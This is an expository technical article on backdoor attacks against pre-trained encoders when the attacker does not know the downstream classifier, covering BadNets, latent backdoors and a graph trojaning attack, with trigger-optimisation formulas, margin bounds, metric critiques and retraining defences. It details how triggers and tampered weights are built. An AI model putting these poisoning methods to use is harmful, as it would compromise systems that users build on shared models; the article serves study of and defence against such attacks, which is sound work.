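# Backdoor attacks on machine-learning models when the attacker does not know the final classifier

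## How a backdoor can reach a classifier the attacker never sees

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Most of the research has been on image classification, where the trigger is often a small patch in a corner of the picture and the attacker usually wants one particular label, called the target class.

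Such attacks are possible because few people train a large model entirely by themselves. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes users who take a dataset from someone else, users who hand the training to an outside platform, and users who take a finished model. The attacker's control grows in that order. An attacker who supplies the finished model can alter anything except how the user handles inputs when running it.

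However, users seldom run a downloaded model unchanged. They usually replace its last part and train the new part on their own data, and the resulting classifier may have labels that the original model never had. An attacker who tampers with the shared model therefore has to plant a backdoor for an output that does not exist yet.

### BadNets and the stamped patch

The earliest backdoor attack on deep neural networks did not at first face this difficulty. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started by copying some images from a training set of handwritten digits. They stamped a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, changed its label, and added the copies to the training set. Ordinary training on this set created the backdoor. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored network's error on clean digits was never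 more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean images, and it failed to give the false label on at most 0.09% of the stamped digits. A user who tests such a network on held-out images will find nothing wrong, because none of those images carries the stamp.

Gu and his co-authors also backdoored a network that classified street signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), and the network classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

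In both experiments the attacker trained the classifier that the victim would use, but in the last experiment in *BadNets* the attacker no longer had that advantage. A user downloads the backdoored network for American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones, which fall into five classes instead of three. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and retrains the other three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The adapted network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network adapted from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the trigger alone accounts for only a small part of the backdoored network's drop in accuracy.

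The surviving backdoor made the Swedish network less accurate on signs with the trigger but did not steer it to any chosen label. Gu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived because some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present, and continued to do so in the Swedish network. Multiplying the input weights of these neurons by 20 reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%. The new layers did not learn to link these neurons to a particular label because the user's clean images hardly ever activated them.

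### Encoder and downstream classifier

All the later attacks depend on a division already present in the Swedish experiment. A modern model often consists of an encoder *f*, which is shared and pre-trained, and a downstream classifier *h*, which the user adds and trains. The encoder turns an input *x* into a list of numbers *f(x)*, called its representation or embedding, and the classifier turns the representation into a label, *h(f(x))*. Most of the expense is in *f*. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) gives the example of CLIP, whose image encoder OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs by contrastive learning, a way of learning without labels. The classifier *h* is usually far simpler. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020), which attacks networks that process graphs such as molecules, mentions a single fully connected layer as typical.

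Attackers can corrupt *f* through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, they only alter or add training examples, and someone else does the training. In model poisoning, they change the weights directly. *BadNets* allowed its attacker to do either, but the experiments relied mainly on poisoned data. For image encoders, *The Platonic Defense* (2026) makes the same distinction between attacks that slip images into the unlabelled pre-training data and *BadEncoder*, which modifies the encoder's parameters. An attacker who sets the weights can adjust them until the representations are as desired, but one who only supplies data has to anticipate the effect it will have when someone else trains on it. This leads to nested optimisation, where one optimisation problem depends on the solution of another.

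Neither route requires access to the user's own data, and both leave it clean. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also considers an attacker who poisons the user's dataset without knowing anything about the encoder, and one who poisons both the dataset and the encoder with the same trigger.

The attacker's two aims are easy to write down. Let *f₀* be the honest encoder, *f* the tampered one, *T(x)* the input *x* with the trigger added, and *t* the target class. In the formulation of Xi and colleagues, slightly simplified, the attacker wants

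*h(f(T(x))) = t* for any input *x*, and

*h(f(x)) = h(f₀(x))* for any clean input *x*.

The condition on triggered inputs makes the attack work, and the condition on clean inputs keeps it hidden. The notation uses *h* for two slightly different classifiers. The user trains *h* on top of whichever encoder they have, so the *h* trained on *f* differs slightly from the one that would have been trained on *f₀*, and the two should not be expected to agree on every input. Zhang and colleagues state the aims more loosely and realistically, requiring that accuracy on clean inputs and the share of triggered inputs classified as *t* each stay above some threshold.

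The attacker cannot use either condition directly, because both contain *h*, which does not exist when the attacker does the work. The attacker instead replaces them with conditions on *f* alone. This involves collecting one or more reference inputs, which are clean examples of the target class, and trying to bring *f(T(x))* close to the representation of a reference input *r* while keeping *f(x)* close to *f₀(x)* for clean inputs. The attacker can check both conditions without any classifier. Whether they are good enough substitutes depends on what sort of classifier is used later and on what else the attacker does not know.

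### Four things that may be unknown

Papers in this field often advertise that the attacker does not know the final classifier. They do not all mean the same thing by it. At least four separate facts may be missing:

- the form of the classifier, for instance a single linear layer, a small neural network or a random forest;
- its label set;
- the data on which the user trains it;
- the layers that the user retrains, which may include some or all of the encoder.

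General surveys classify the attacker's knowledge differently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides it into knowledge of the training data, the model and the test inputs. This suits poisoning attacks in general but does not separate three of these four unknowns. Attackers can differ sharply in which of them they face. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), for example, the attacker has the target model's training data but does not know its architecture, which is nearly the opposite of an attacker who built the victim's encoder but has never seen the victim's data.

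Some attacks tamper with a shared model. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) tied a trigger to an internal layer of an image model, and *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) targeted users who retrain the whole model.

| Attack | Known about the labels | Held in place of the user's data | Layers the user retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | The target class will be among them | Samples of the target class and of similar classes | Only layers beyond a known point |
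| Xi and colleagues | The classes of the task | A small labelled sample from the task itself, 1% by default | Unknown; all of them in most tests |
| Jia and colleagues | The task and the target class | At least one reference input, plus unlabelled images | None of the encoder |
| Jin and colleagues | The kind of task and the meaning of the target class | A separate dataset for the same kind of task | All |

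No attacker in the table lacks all four kinds of knowledge. Xi's graph attack is described in the strongest terms, as requiring "no knowledge regarding downstream models or fine-tuning strategies", and that description is fair on both points. But its attacker has labelled examples from the user's own task. Jia's attacker has no such examples but, unlike Xi's, relies on the encoder staying unchanged.

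The four gaps in knowledge also differ in how much they hinder the attacker. Not knowing the classifier's form matters least. When Xi and colleagues put naive Bayes, random forest and gradient boosting classifiers on top of the same kind of graph encoder, between 90.1% and 99.5% of triggered inputs still went to the target class. Not knowing the label set makes the outcome harder to control. If the user's task has no stop signs, inputs with a trigger that imitates a stop sign will get whatever label the user's classifier assigns to such inputs. *DSBA* (2026), which presents an attack on image encoders, describes an attacker "lacking knowledge of downstream tasks". Such an attacker can still choose the representation that triggered inputs will get, but cannot guarantee which label a given user's classifier will assign to it.

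### Why closeness in representation carries over

Suppose the encoder gives a triggered picture exactly the same representation as a real stop sign. Any classifier *h* must then give the two the same label, because the representation is its only input. This holds whether or not *h* is linear, and however carefully it was trained.

In practice, the early layers' outputs for triggered inputs match those for the target class only approximately. Yao and colleagues argue in a short lemma that if these layers stay frozen and the outputs are very similar, the model will still give triggered inputs the target label, however the user trains the later layers. The proof is loose because it doesn't specify how similar the outputs must be, and later layers can magnify a small difference. For a linear classifier, one can calculate how similar they must be.

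A linear classifier has a weight vector *w_k* and a constant *b_k* for each class *k*. It gives a representation *z* the score *w_k · z + b_k* and picks the class with the highest score. Let *z* be the representation of a reference input which the classifier correctly assigns to the target class *t*, and call the lead of *t* over some rival class *j* the margin. A triggered input has a representation *z′* at distance *d* from *z*. In going from *z* to *z′* the constants cancel, and the score gap between *t* and *j* changes by *(w_t − w_j) · (z′ − z)*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a product of two vectors by the product of their lengths,

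change in the score gap ≤ ||*w_t − w_j*|| × *d*.

If the weight distance ||*w_t − w_j*|| is 2 and the margin is 1.0, a triggered input at *d* = 0.3 can shrink the gap by at most 0.6, so *t* stays ahead of *j* by at least 0.4. At *d* = 0.6, the gap can shrink by as much as 1.2, and *j* could win by 0.2. The safe distance is the margin divided by the weight distance, here 0.5. With more than two classes, the attacker needs *d* to be below the smallest such ratio over all the rivals. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper on adversarial examples, uses the same ratio for the shortest distance an input must move to change a linear classifier's label, whereas here it is the representation that moves.

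A displacement of *d* = 0.6 might change the label, but does not always do so. The worst case arises only if the displacement points straight from *t* towards *j*. If it is at 60 degrees to that line, the target class loses only 0.6 of its lead and the label stays the same. An attack can therefore succeed well beyond the distance at which success is certain.

A robust encoder can also help protect the classifiers built on it. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves two theorems that bound the robustness of a linear predictor by the robustness of the representation beneath it. If small changes to an input barely move the representation, they also barely change the predictor's output. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger is a small change to the input that moves the representation a long way, to a place the attacker chose.

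This reasoning depends on several assumptions, and the most important is that the encoder stays fixed. The distance *d* is measured under the encoder that the attacker released. If the user retrains the encoder's weights, *z* and *z′* both move, perhaps differently, and the bound gives no information about the new distance. Jin and colleagues report that the success rate of Yao's attack falls from 99% to 0% when the user retrains all the layers.

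The user's classifier must also label the reference input correctly. If it mistakes the attacker's picture of a stop sign for something else, triggered inputs will get the same wrong label. The attacker cannot check this in advance and does not know the margin or the weight distance. Making *d* as small as possible is sensible, but no value above zero comes with a guarantee.

Yao's and Xi's attacks define "close" using measures based on ordinary distance, as the bound does. Jia's uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two representations, not their lengths, so two representations can point the same way and still lie far apart. The measures agree only if all representations have the same length. At length 1, a distance of 0.3 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.955, and a distance of 0.6 to one of 0.82, so a similarity that sounds high can already be outside the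 example's safe zone.

The classifier *h* may not be linear, but Xi and colleagues suggest that most downstream classifiers are close enough. They call a classifier "pseudo-linear" if distances in its output grow in proportion to distances in the representation, and argue that users with little data can hardly train anything much more complicated. This explanation fits their own random forest poorly. A forest decides by thresholds, so two representations can be arbitrarily close and still fall on opposite sides of one. Of the three classifiers, the forest had the lowest attack success rate, but it was still 90.1%. Evidently, closeness between representations carries over in practice to the outputs of some classifiers for which no bound of this kind holds.

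### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and flip rate

Researchers judge these attacks by two measurements, one for each of the attacker's aims. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the classifier labels correctly. It means little unless compared with the clean accuracy of a classifier that the same user would have built on the honest encoder. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class.

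The attack success rate is flawed because an input may already belong to the target class. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter flip rate, which counts only inputs from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class after the trigger is added but not before.

The same trigger effect can produce very different success rates, depending on the definition. Suppose a test set has 100 images, 40 of them from the target class. Without the trigger, the classifier labels all 40 correctly but also mistakes 6 of the other 60 for the target class. Adding the trigger to every image makes it mistake 3 more. The classifier now assigns 40 + 6 + 3 = 49 of the 100 triggered images to the target class, an attack success rate of 49%. The flip rate, which counts only the 3 changed labels among the 60 images from other classes, is 5%. Zhang and colleagues use a definition in between,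 which excludes images of the target class but keeps the earlier mistakes, and would give 9 out of 60, or 15%.

Published results contain gaps of this size. Jia and colleagues also measured the attack success rate on classifiers with no backdoor. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was 37.53% with one encoder and 46.11% with another. They attribute these high rates to their target, the digit one, which is the most common class. The classifiers were also rather weak, with clean accuracies of 58.50% and 55.35%, and any digit they mistook for a one would have counted as a success. Xi and colleagues limited the problem by always choosing the rarest class as the target.

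Jin and colleagues tried several attacks on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with only two classes, using "no tumor" as the target. Yao's attack had a flip rate of only 1.89%, so its success rate of 57.02% makes the backdoor look much more effective than it was. Jin's own attack had a success rate of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%.

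## The latent backdoor of 2019, tied to an internal layer

When Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored network to Swedish signs, the neurons that responded to the trigger survived, but the new layers never learned to link them to a label. Yao and colleagues solved this problem by designing a trigger that makes the lower layers produce the same output as they do for the attacker's target, for example a certain person's face. A user who trains the new layers to recognise that person then unknowingly trains them to respond to the trigger as well.

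Yao and colleagues call the shared model the teacher and the user's model the student. The student copies the teacher's first *N* − 1 layers and adds a new last layer for the user's own labels. The user then freezes the first *K* layers, which serve as the encoder, and trains the rest, which serve as the downstream classifier.

In the paper's main example, a company builds a face recognition system for its staff from a teacher model that recognises celebrities. The attacker's target is an employee for whom the released teacher has no label, so the backdoor cannot yet cause the intended mistake. The paper therefore calls it latent. It becomes active when the company adds the employee as a class and trains the student model on clean photographs.

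The attacker must be able to retrain the teacher, collect some examples of the target class, and know which layers the user will freeze. Yao and colleagues consider it realistic to know the layers because the instructions for a pre-trained model often specify them, and they cite tutorials from Google and Facebook that recommend training only the last one.

*Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2019) describes an attack that matched internal features before the latent backdoor did. In that attack, the attacker leaves the teacher unchanged and makes two different images produce similar features at one of its frozen layers. The latent backdoor changes the teacher itself, so that one trigger works on any image.

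### Finding the trigger and changing the weights

The attacker first gives the teacher a temporary last layer that includes the target class, then retrains the model on clean images of the target and of other classes from a similar task. This retraining matters most when the teacher's task is far from the user's, as when the teacher recognises faces and the student will identify people by their irises.

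The next step is to find the trigger. A mask *m* has the value 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, and Δ holds the trigger's colours. The triggered version of an image *x* is

*T(x) = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ*,

where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker fixes the mask in advance and searches only for the colours. Let *f(x)* be the output of the internal layer to which the attacker ties the backdoor, numbered *K_t*. With the model's weights held fixed, the attacker looks for the Δ that minimises

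Σ_x Σ_r ||*f(T(x)) − f(r)*||²,

where *x* runs over all the attacker's clean images and *r* over those of the target class.

The double sum is simpler than it looks. If there are *n* target images and φ is the average of their representations, then for each *x*

Σ_r ||*f(T(x)) − f(r)*||² = *n* ||*f(T(x)) − φ*||² + Σ_r ||*f(r) − φ*||².

The last term does not contain the trigger, so the search pulls every triggered image towards a single point, the average representation of the target class.

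A trigger alone can only do so much, so the attacker then keeps it fixed and changes the weights. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the training loss is

*ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ* ||*f(T(x)) − φ*||²,

where *F(x)* is the whole model's prediction and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The second term continues to pull triggered images towards φ. By itself it would allow the model to give every image the same representation, which would make it useless. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and it prevents this by requiring the model to keep telling clean images apart.

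Both steps were necessary. When Yao and colleagues skipped the search and tried 100 random patterns on traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed below 20%, and clean accuracy varied unpredictably. They think a trigger that already moves images in the right direction makes the weight training more likely to converge.

Finally, the attacker replaces the temporary last layer with the original one. This removes the target's label but leaves the altered weights in the layers up to *K_t*, so the teacher may not regain its original performance. Yao and colleagues measured accuracy only on the students. When Jin and colleagues reproduced the attack on an image model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the model's ImageNet accuracy was 74.05% after they planted a backdoor for aerial scenes and 63.76% after they planted one for tissue images. The teacher seems to have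 lost more accuracy when the target task was further from everyday photographs.

### Lemma 1 and the missing margin

In Lemma 1, Yao and colleagues argue that the latent backdoor will, with high probability, become a working one in the student if the user freezes at least the first *K_t* layers and the target class is among the student's labels.

The proof relies on frozen layers giving the same output before and after the user's training, so triggered images and target images stay similar at layer *K_t*. Yao and colleagues conclude that an accurate student will assign triggered images to the target class "with the same probability".

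*TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, supports the part about freezing. Pang, Zhang and colleagues put several kinds of classifier, including a support vector machine and a random forest, on top of an image model with a latent backdoor. The attack success rate was between 99.8% and 99.9% with each one.

The step from similar representations to the same label needs a margin condition like the one for linear classifiers, with an allowance for how much several trained layers can magnify differences. Suppose that the layers above *K_t* turn a distance *d* between two representations into a distance of at most *Ld* between the two lists of class scores. The gap between any two scores can then change by at most √2 × *Ld*, an inequality that Jin and colleagues also use in their own analysis. The target class is certain to win if

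margin at φ > √2 × *L* × *d*.

With *L* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, for example, the margin must exceed 1.41. Lemma 1 does not include *L*, *d* or the margin, and Yao and colleagues do not report values for them, so the measured success rates are the only evidence of whether the representations were close enough.

### Results on four recognition tasks

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In the first, the teacher recognised the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and the student recognised 5 to 9. In the second, the teacher recognised German traffic signs and the student recognised 17 classes of American ones. In the third, the teacher recognised celebrity faces and the student recognised the faces of 65 other people. The fourth used the same teacher as the third, but the student identified 520 people by their irises. In all four tasks, the trigger was a square covering 4% of the image in the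 bottom right corner, and the user froze every layer up to *K_t*.

| Task | Target images | Attack success rate | Attack success rate with one target image | Clean accuracy, tampered teacher | Clean accuracy, honest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
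| Irises | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The clean accuracies are for student models whose attacker had several target images. The figures for one target image are averages over 20 runs, or 16 for the iris-recognition task.

These numbers do not fit the lemma's claim about probability. The traffic-sign student was only 85.6% accurate, but the attack succeeded every time. With one target image, the digit student was 97.5% accurate, and the attack failed more than half the time even though the user had frozen the right layers and included the target class. Accuracy averages over all classes and images, whereas the attack depends on how the student labels one small region around φ. A student with high overall accuracy may still split that region between classes, and a less accurate one may label it correctly.

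Yao and colleagues attribute the weaker results with one image to the difficulty of learning a class's features from a single example. They suggest that digits suffered most because that model had only four layers, which gave it less freedom to rearrange its representations. Another possible reason is that a single image may be untypical of its class. In the digit task the user trained only the last layer, so the student's scores were linear in the representation. The margin at the average of 45 images is therefore the average of their 45 margins, and a few images with low margins have little effect. With one image, the result depends entirely on that image's margin. The success rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

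Yao and colleagues measured success by adding the trigger to images from the attacker's data, so the student for digits 5 to 9 was tested on triggered pictures of 0 to 4. None of these belonged to the target class, which avoids one common source of inflated rates. However, the student has only five labels and must assign one of them to every picture, with or without the trigger. If it spread pictures of 0 to 4 evenly across those labels, 20% would land in the target class by chance, so the 46.6% success rate should be compared with that figure. For the other tasks, the same calculation gives about 6% or less. Yao and colleagues also tried the trigger on the student's own test images and found matching success rates.

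The attack also needed little other data. For faces, it had a 100% success rate with images of eight people besides the target and 83.6% with images of two.

The paper describes the students' clean accuracy as comparable to that of students built on a teacher without the backdoor. This is true of three tasks, where accuracy was slightly higher, but on face recognition it fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, so the error rate more than tripled, from 2.6% to 8.2%. Part of this drop depended on the choice of layer, since accuracy was 94.0% when Yao and colleagues moved the backdoor from layer 14 to layer 15 of the 16 and the user froze 15 layers. A company that had built only one student would not know that a better one was possible, but a company that compared several teachers might well have chosen another.

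### Target images from other sources

In these experiments, the attacker's target images came from the same collection as the user's training data. A real attacker would probably have to find them elsewhere, so Yao and colleagues ran three more tests.

For traffic signs, the researchers photographed American stop signs with smartphones. The paper gives the number of photographs as 10 in one place and 16 in another. The attack success rate was 100% on a student trained with a standard set of American signs. For irises, they cropped five pictures of the target's eyes from portraits found online, while the student learned from photographs that eight volunteers had taken of their own eyes. The success rate was 90.8%. The last test used ten low-resolution portraits of a politician, while the student learned 13 faces from high-resolution videos of members of Congress. The success rate was 99.8%.

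With only one target image, the rates were 67.1%, 77.1% and 90.0%, at most three points lower than in the corresponding earlier tests. The comparison is rough because the iris and face student models had to distinguish far fewer people this time, but the number of target images seems to matter more than their source.

The example with politicians also illustrates an attack on a class that nobody has added yet. The hypothetical attacker does not know who the next president will be, so they plant a backdoor for each of several candidates. The success rate stayed close to 100% for up to three targets but fell to 60% for nine, because the weights had to satisfy more triggers at once.

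All three tests varied the source of the target images. None involved photographing a trigger on a real object, which Gu and colleagues had done with a yellow note on a stop sign, so they provide little evidence on whether the computed pattern would still work when printed, viewed at an angle or poorly lit.

### Retraining the earlier layers

The result most damaging to the attack comes from the paper's section on defences, where Yao and colleagues tied a backdoor to layer 14 of the 16-layer face model and varied how many layers the user froze. The attack worked when the user froze 14 or 15 layers, but its success rate dropped to 0% if the user retrained any layer before layer 14.

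Lemma 1 does not apply here because the layers up to *K_t* are no longer fixed. The user's training loss pushes the student to keep the target's photographs together, since they share a label. The user's training data includes no triggered images, so nothing keeps those images near the target class.

Pang and colleagues found a case in which the backdoor did survive. They retrained every layer of a model with a latent backdoor, and the attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 95.3%. In the same test, the success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell to 30.4%. However, the pre-training and the user's task used the same dataset, CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The model had already learned the user's task, so retraining changed it little. An analysis by Jin and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. It shows that, under a smoothness assumption, the distance the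 weights can move in a given number of steps is at most proportional to the size of the first gradient, which measures how strongly the user's data initially push the weights.

When Pang and colleagues moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, the success rate was 10.0%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. This result is harder to interpret because, if CIFAR-10 had no class corresponding to the target, the lemma would not predict success even with frozen layers.

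Jin and colleagues' test, which used a new task and full retraining, is closer to the attack's intended setting. On 45 kinds of aerial scene, the attack success rate was 2.26% with one encoder and 1.88% with another, against a chance level of 2.2%. When the user's aerial images came from a different dataset than the attacker's, the flip rate was below 1% with all three encoders tested. They do not report a run with frozen layers, which would have confirmed that their version of the backdoor worked at all. Still, their results agree with those of Yao and colleagues, and later researchers had to design attacks specifically for full retraining.

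### Why users may still freeze layers

Much of the appeal of a pre-trained model is that users can freeze its layers, so they may not retrain all of it even if doing so would remove the backdoor. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on reconstructing the weights of neural networks, distinguishes three approaches: training only the last layer, which is very efficient; training several layers, which suits a task less similar to the original one if the user has enough data; and training the whole model. Zhang and colleagues add that users with little computing power can typically train only part of the model.

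Yao and colleagues emphasise the lack of data. A user who has a few photographs per person and retrains all 16 layers may get a model that memorises those photographs and does worse on new ones. In their face experiment, clean accuracy fell as the user retrained more layers, but the paper shows this only as a curve and gives no figure for the loss. In the slides for *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, the conference version of the paper, the accuracy axis runs from 80% to 100%. The student model with 14 frozen layers was 91.8% accurate, so if the axis shows the whole curve, full retraining lowered accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points.

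Retraining more layers does not always reduce accuracy. With a teacher that had no backdoor, the iris student was 90.4% accurate when the user trained only the last layer and 94.4% when the user trained the last two, even with only about 16 images per person. Jin's fully retrained models of aerial scenes were over 92% accurate. The defence's effect on accuracy therefore depends on the task and the amount of data, and a user can measure it by training both versions.

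The other defences that Yao and colleagues tried worked less well. Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, two general backdoor defences, did not help in practice. Blurring the input images brought the attack success rate below 20% only when accuracy on clean images had fallen below 65%.

A user who lacks the resources to retrain every layer needs to know which ones to retrain. In all four tasks, the earliest layer at which the attack worked well was either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected layer after it. Earlier layers have very large outputs, about 25,000 numbers in the face model, and training the weights often failed to converge there. Yao and colleagues suggest that users simulate the attack on a downloaded teacher to find the earliest layer at which it works, and then "fine-tune the layers after that". By their own lemma, this would leave the backdoor intact, because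 the retraining has to include layers before the one that holds it. The simulation is also limited by the user's data and computing power, so an attacker with more of both might succeed at an earlier layer.

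## The Graph Trojaning Attack, which treats trigger search as nested optimisation

Yao and colleagues searched once for a trigger on the original weights, then kept it fixed while they trained new weights. But training changes the weights, so the trigger that best suited the old weights may not suit the new ones. Ideally, an attacker would judge each candidate trigger by the model that results from training with it.

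Xi and colleagues set up the trigger search as a nested optimisation in their Graph Trojaning Attack, which targets models that classify graphs, such as molecules or the call structure of a program. A small extra network makes a different trigger for each input.

### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode the chemical element and the charge.

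Each layer of a graph neural network updates a node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours, using weights learned in training, so after *K* layers a node's numbers depend on everything up to *K* edges away. A final step, the readout, pools all the nodes' numbers into one list, which represents the whole graph and is the input to the downstream classifier.

Suppose three atoms in a row start with the values 1, 0 and 0, and each layer replaces an atom's value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. After one layer the values are 1/2, 1/3 and 0. After two layers they are 5/12, 5/18 and 1/6. The third atom's value now depends on the first's, although no bond joins them. An attacker who changes a few atoms can therefore shift the representation of the whole molecule.

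### A trigger fitted to each graph

The trigger in this attack is a small subgraph, made up of a few nodes, their features and the edges between them. To insert it, the attacker looks for the group of nodes in the input whose edges would need the fewest changes to match the trigger's, and replaces that group with the trigger.

A universal trigger is the same subgraph for every input. Xi and colleagues expected this to work less well because it ignores the differences between graphs, so they trained a generator that fits the trigger to its surroundings. An attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, encodes the nodes that the trigger will replace. The generator joins two of these nodes with an edge if their encodings, after a learned transformation, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Another learned function sets each node's features. The attacker therefore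 searches over the generator's weights and must use the generator each time they trigger the backdoor.

An edge is present only if similarity reaches a threshold, so a small change in similarity usually changes nothing and gives the search no gradient to follow. *GraphBackdoor*, the simplified code that Xi and his co-authors released, ignores the threshold when it computes gradients. The trigger also depends on which nodes it replaces, and the choice of nodes depends on the trigger, so Xi and colleagues start from a random group of nodes and update the trigger and the group in turn.

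These triggers can take up a large part of the input. Xi and colleagues tried triggers of two to six nodes, and six nodes are about a third of an average molecule in their Toxicant dataset and about three quarters of an average graph in their fingerprint dataset. Yao's patch, by comparison, covered 4% of an image. However, the attack worked equally well on malware graphs with about 600 nodes each, so overwriting much of the input cannot fully explain its success.

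### The inner and outer problems

Let *θ* stand for the encoder's weights, *f_θ* for the encoder with those weights, and *T_g(x)* for the graph *x* with the trigger *g* inserted. The outer problem is to choose the trigger:

minimise *A(θ_g, g)* over *g*.

Here *θ_g* is the solution of an inner problem, which trains the model for that particular trigger:

*θ_g* minimises *R(θ, g)* over *θ*.

*A* is the attack loss and *R* the retention loss, which is meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Since the attacker does not have the user's classifier, Xi and colleagues define both losses on representations:

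*A(θ, g)* = average of ||*f_θ(T_g(x)) − f_θ(r)*||,

*R(θ, g)* = average of ||*f_θ(x) − f₀(x)*||.

In the attack loss, *x* ranges over the attacker's graphs outside the target class, and *r* ranges over those in it. In the retention loss, *x* ranges over all of the attacker's graphs, and *f₀* is the honest encoder.

In the nested problem, the attacker chooses only *g*, and training then determines *θ*. This describes data poisoning well, where someone else trains the model. In an ordinary optimisation problem, the attacker would adjust *g* and *θ* together to minimise some combination of the two losses.

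It fits Xi's attacker less well. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a survey of attacks on graph networks, classes the attack as data poisoning in which the attacker also controls the training loss. But this attacker trains the model and releases the finished weights, so they could train *θ* to lower the attack loss directly, as Yao and colleagues did.

### The cost of an exact solution

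To solve the nested problem exactly, the attacker must retrain the model after every change to the trigger. For example, if the search makes 200 trigger updates and each requires 100 epochs (passes through the training data), it needs 20,000 epochs in total.

If the attacker retrains fully only once every 20 updates, the ten full retrainings take 1,000 epochs. If each of the other 190 updates gets one epoch of training, the total is 1,190 epochs, about a seventeenth of the 20,000 needed to retrain fully at every update.

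Even the exact search might be feasible for this attack, because the inner training uses only the attacker's small sample of the user's task. By default that sample is 1% of the dataset, or about 103 molecules from Toxicant. Training on them for 20,000 epochs means processing about 2.1 million molecules, which is less than five passes through ChEMBL, the 456,000-molecule dataset behind one of the pre-trained models that Xi and colleagues attacked. The computation becomes a serious obstacle when the inner problem is a victim's entire training run on a large dataset. *Sleeper Agent*, a later attack on image models, replaces most of those runs with gradient matching.

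### Alternating updates, look-ahead and resets

Xi and colleagues solve the nested problem approximately by alternating between its two levels. They first hold the trigger fixed and take one or more gradient steps on the retention loss. They then use the new weights to update the trigger in a way that lowers the attack loss.

The simplest trigger update would treat the weights as constant and so ignore the fact that the model will go on to train with the new trigger. To allow for this, Xi and colleagues imagine one further training step of size *ξ* and calculate how the attack loss after that step depends on the trigger:

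∇_g *A*(*θ* − *ξ* ∇_θ *R(θ, g)*, *g*).

Call the weights after the imagined step *θ′*. By the chain rule, the gradient is then

∇_g *A(θ′, g)* − *ξ* × [∇_g ∇_θ *R(θ, g)*] × ∇_θ′ *A(θ′, g)*.

The part before the minus sign is the trigger's direct effect on the input. The rest is its indirect effect, which comes from changing how the model trains.

An example in which *θ* and *g* are single numbers makes this easier to follow. Let the inner loss be (*θ* − 0.5*g*)²/2 and the outer loss (*θ* − 1)²/2. Complete training gives *θ* = 0.5*g*, so the outer loss becomes (0.5*g* − 1)²/2 and the best trigger is *g* = 2. Now compare three ways of calculating the gradient in *g* at the starting point *θ* = *g* = 0:

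- With complete training, it is 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5.
- With a look-ahead step of 0.1, the imagined weight is *θ′* = 0.05*g*, and the gradient is 0.05 × (0 − 1) = −0.05.
- If the attacker ignores training, it is 0, because the outer loss does not contain *g* directly. The search never starts.

The look-ahead gradient has the right sign but is only a tenth of the right size. In this example, a larger update to *g* would compensate. In a real attack, the trigger also has a direct effect, and a short look-ahead gives the indirect effect too little weight relative to the direct one, so the search may head in a somewhat different direction. Looking ahead more steps reduces the error, and ten steps would give a gradient of about −0.33. In the first version of their paper, Xi and colleagues report that using several steps made the search converge faster.

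Alternating updates can also let the weights fall behind the trigger. Suppose *g* has already moved to 1 but the model has taken only one training step of 0.1 towards it. The weight is then 0.05, whereas complete training would give 0.5. Further updates would improve the trigger for a model quite unlike the one that complete training would produce. Xi and colleagues therefore reset the weights periodically by training the model thoroughly on the current trigger.

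### The trigger missing from the retention loss

The nested optimisation is useful only if the inner training depends on the trigger *g*. But *g* does not appear on the right-hand side of the printed formula for *R*, which compares the tampered and honest encoders on clean graphs only. The honest weights make this loss exactly zero for any trigger, so they are always a solution of the inner problem.

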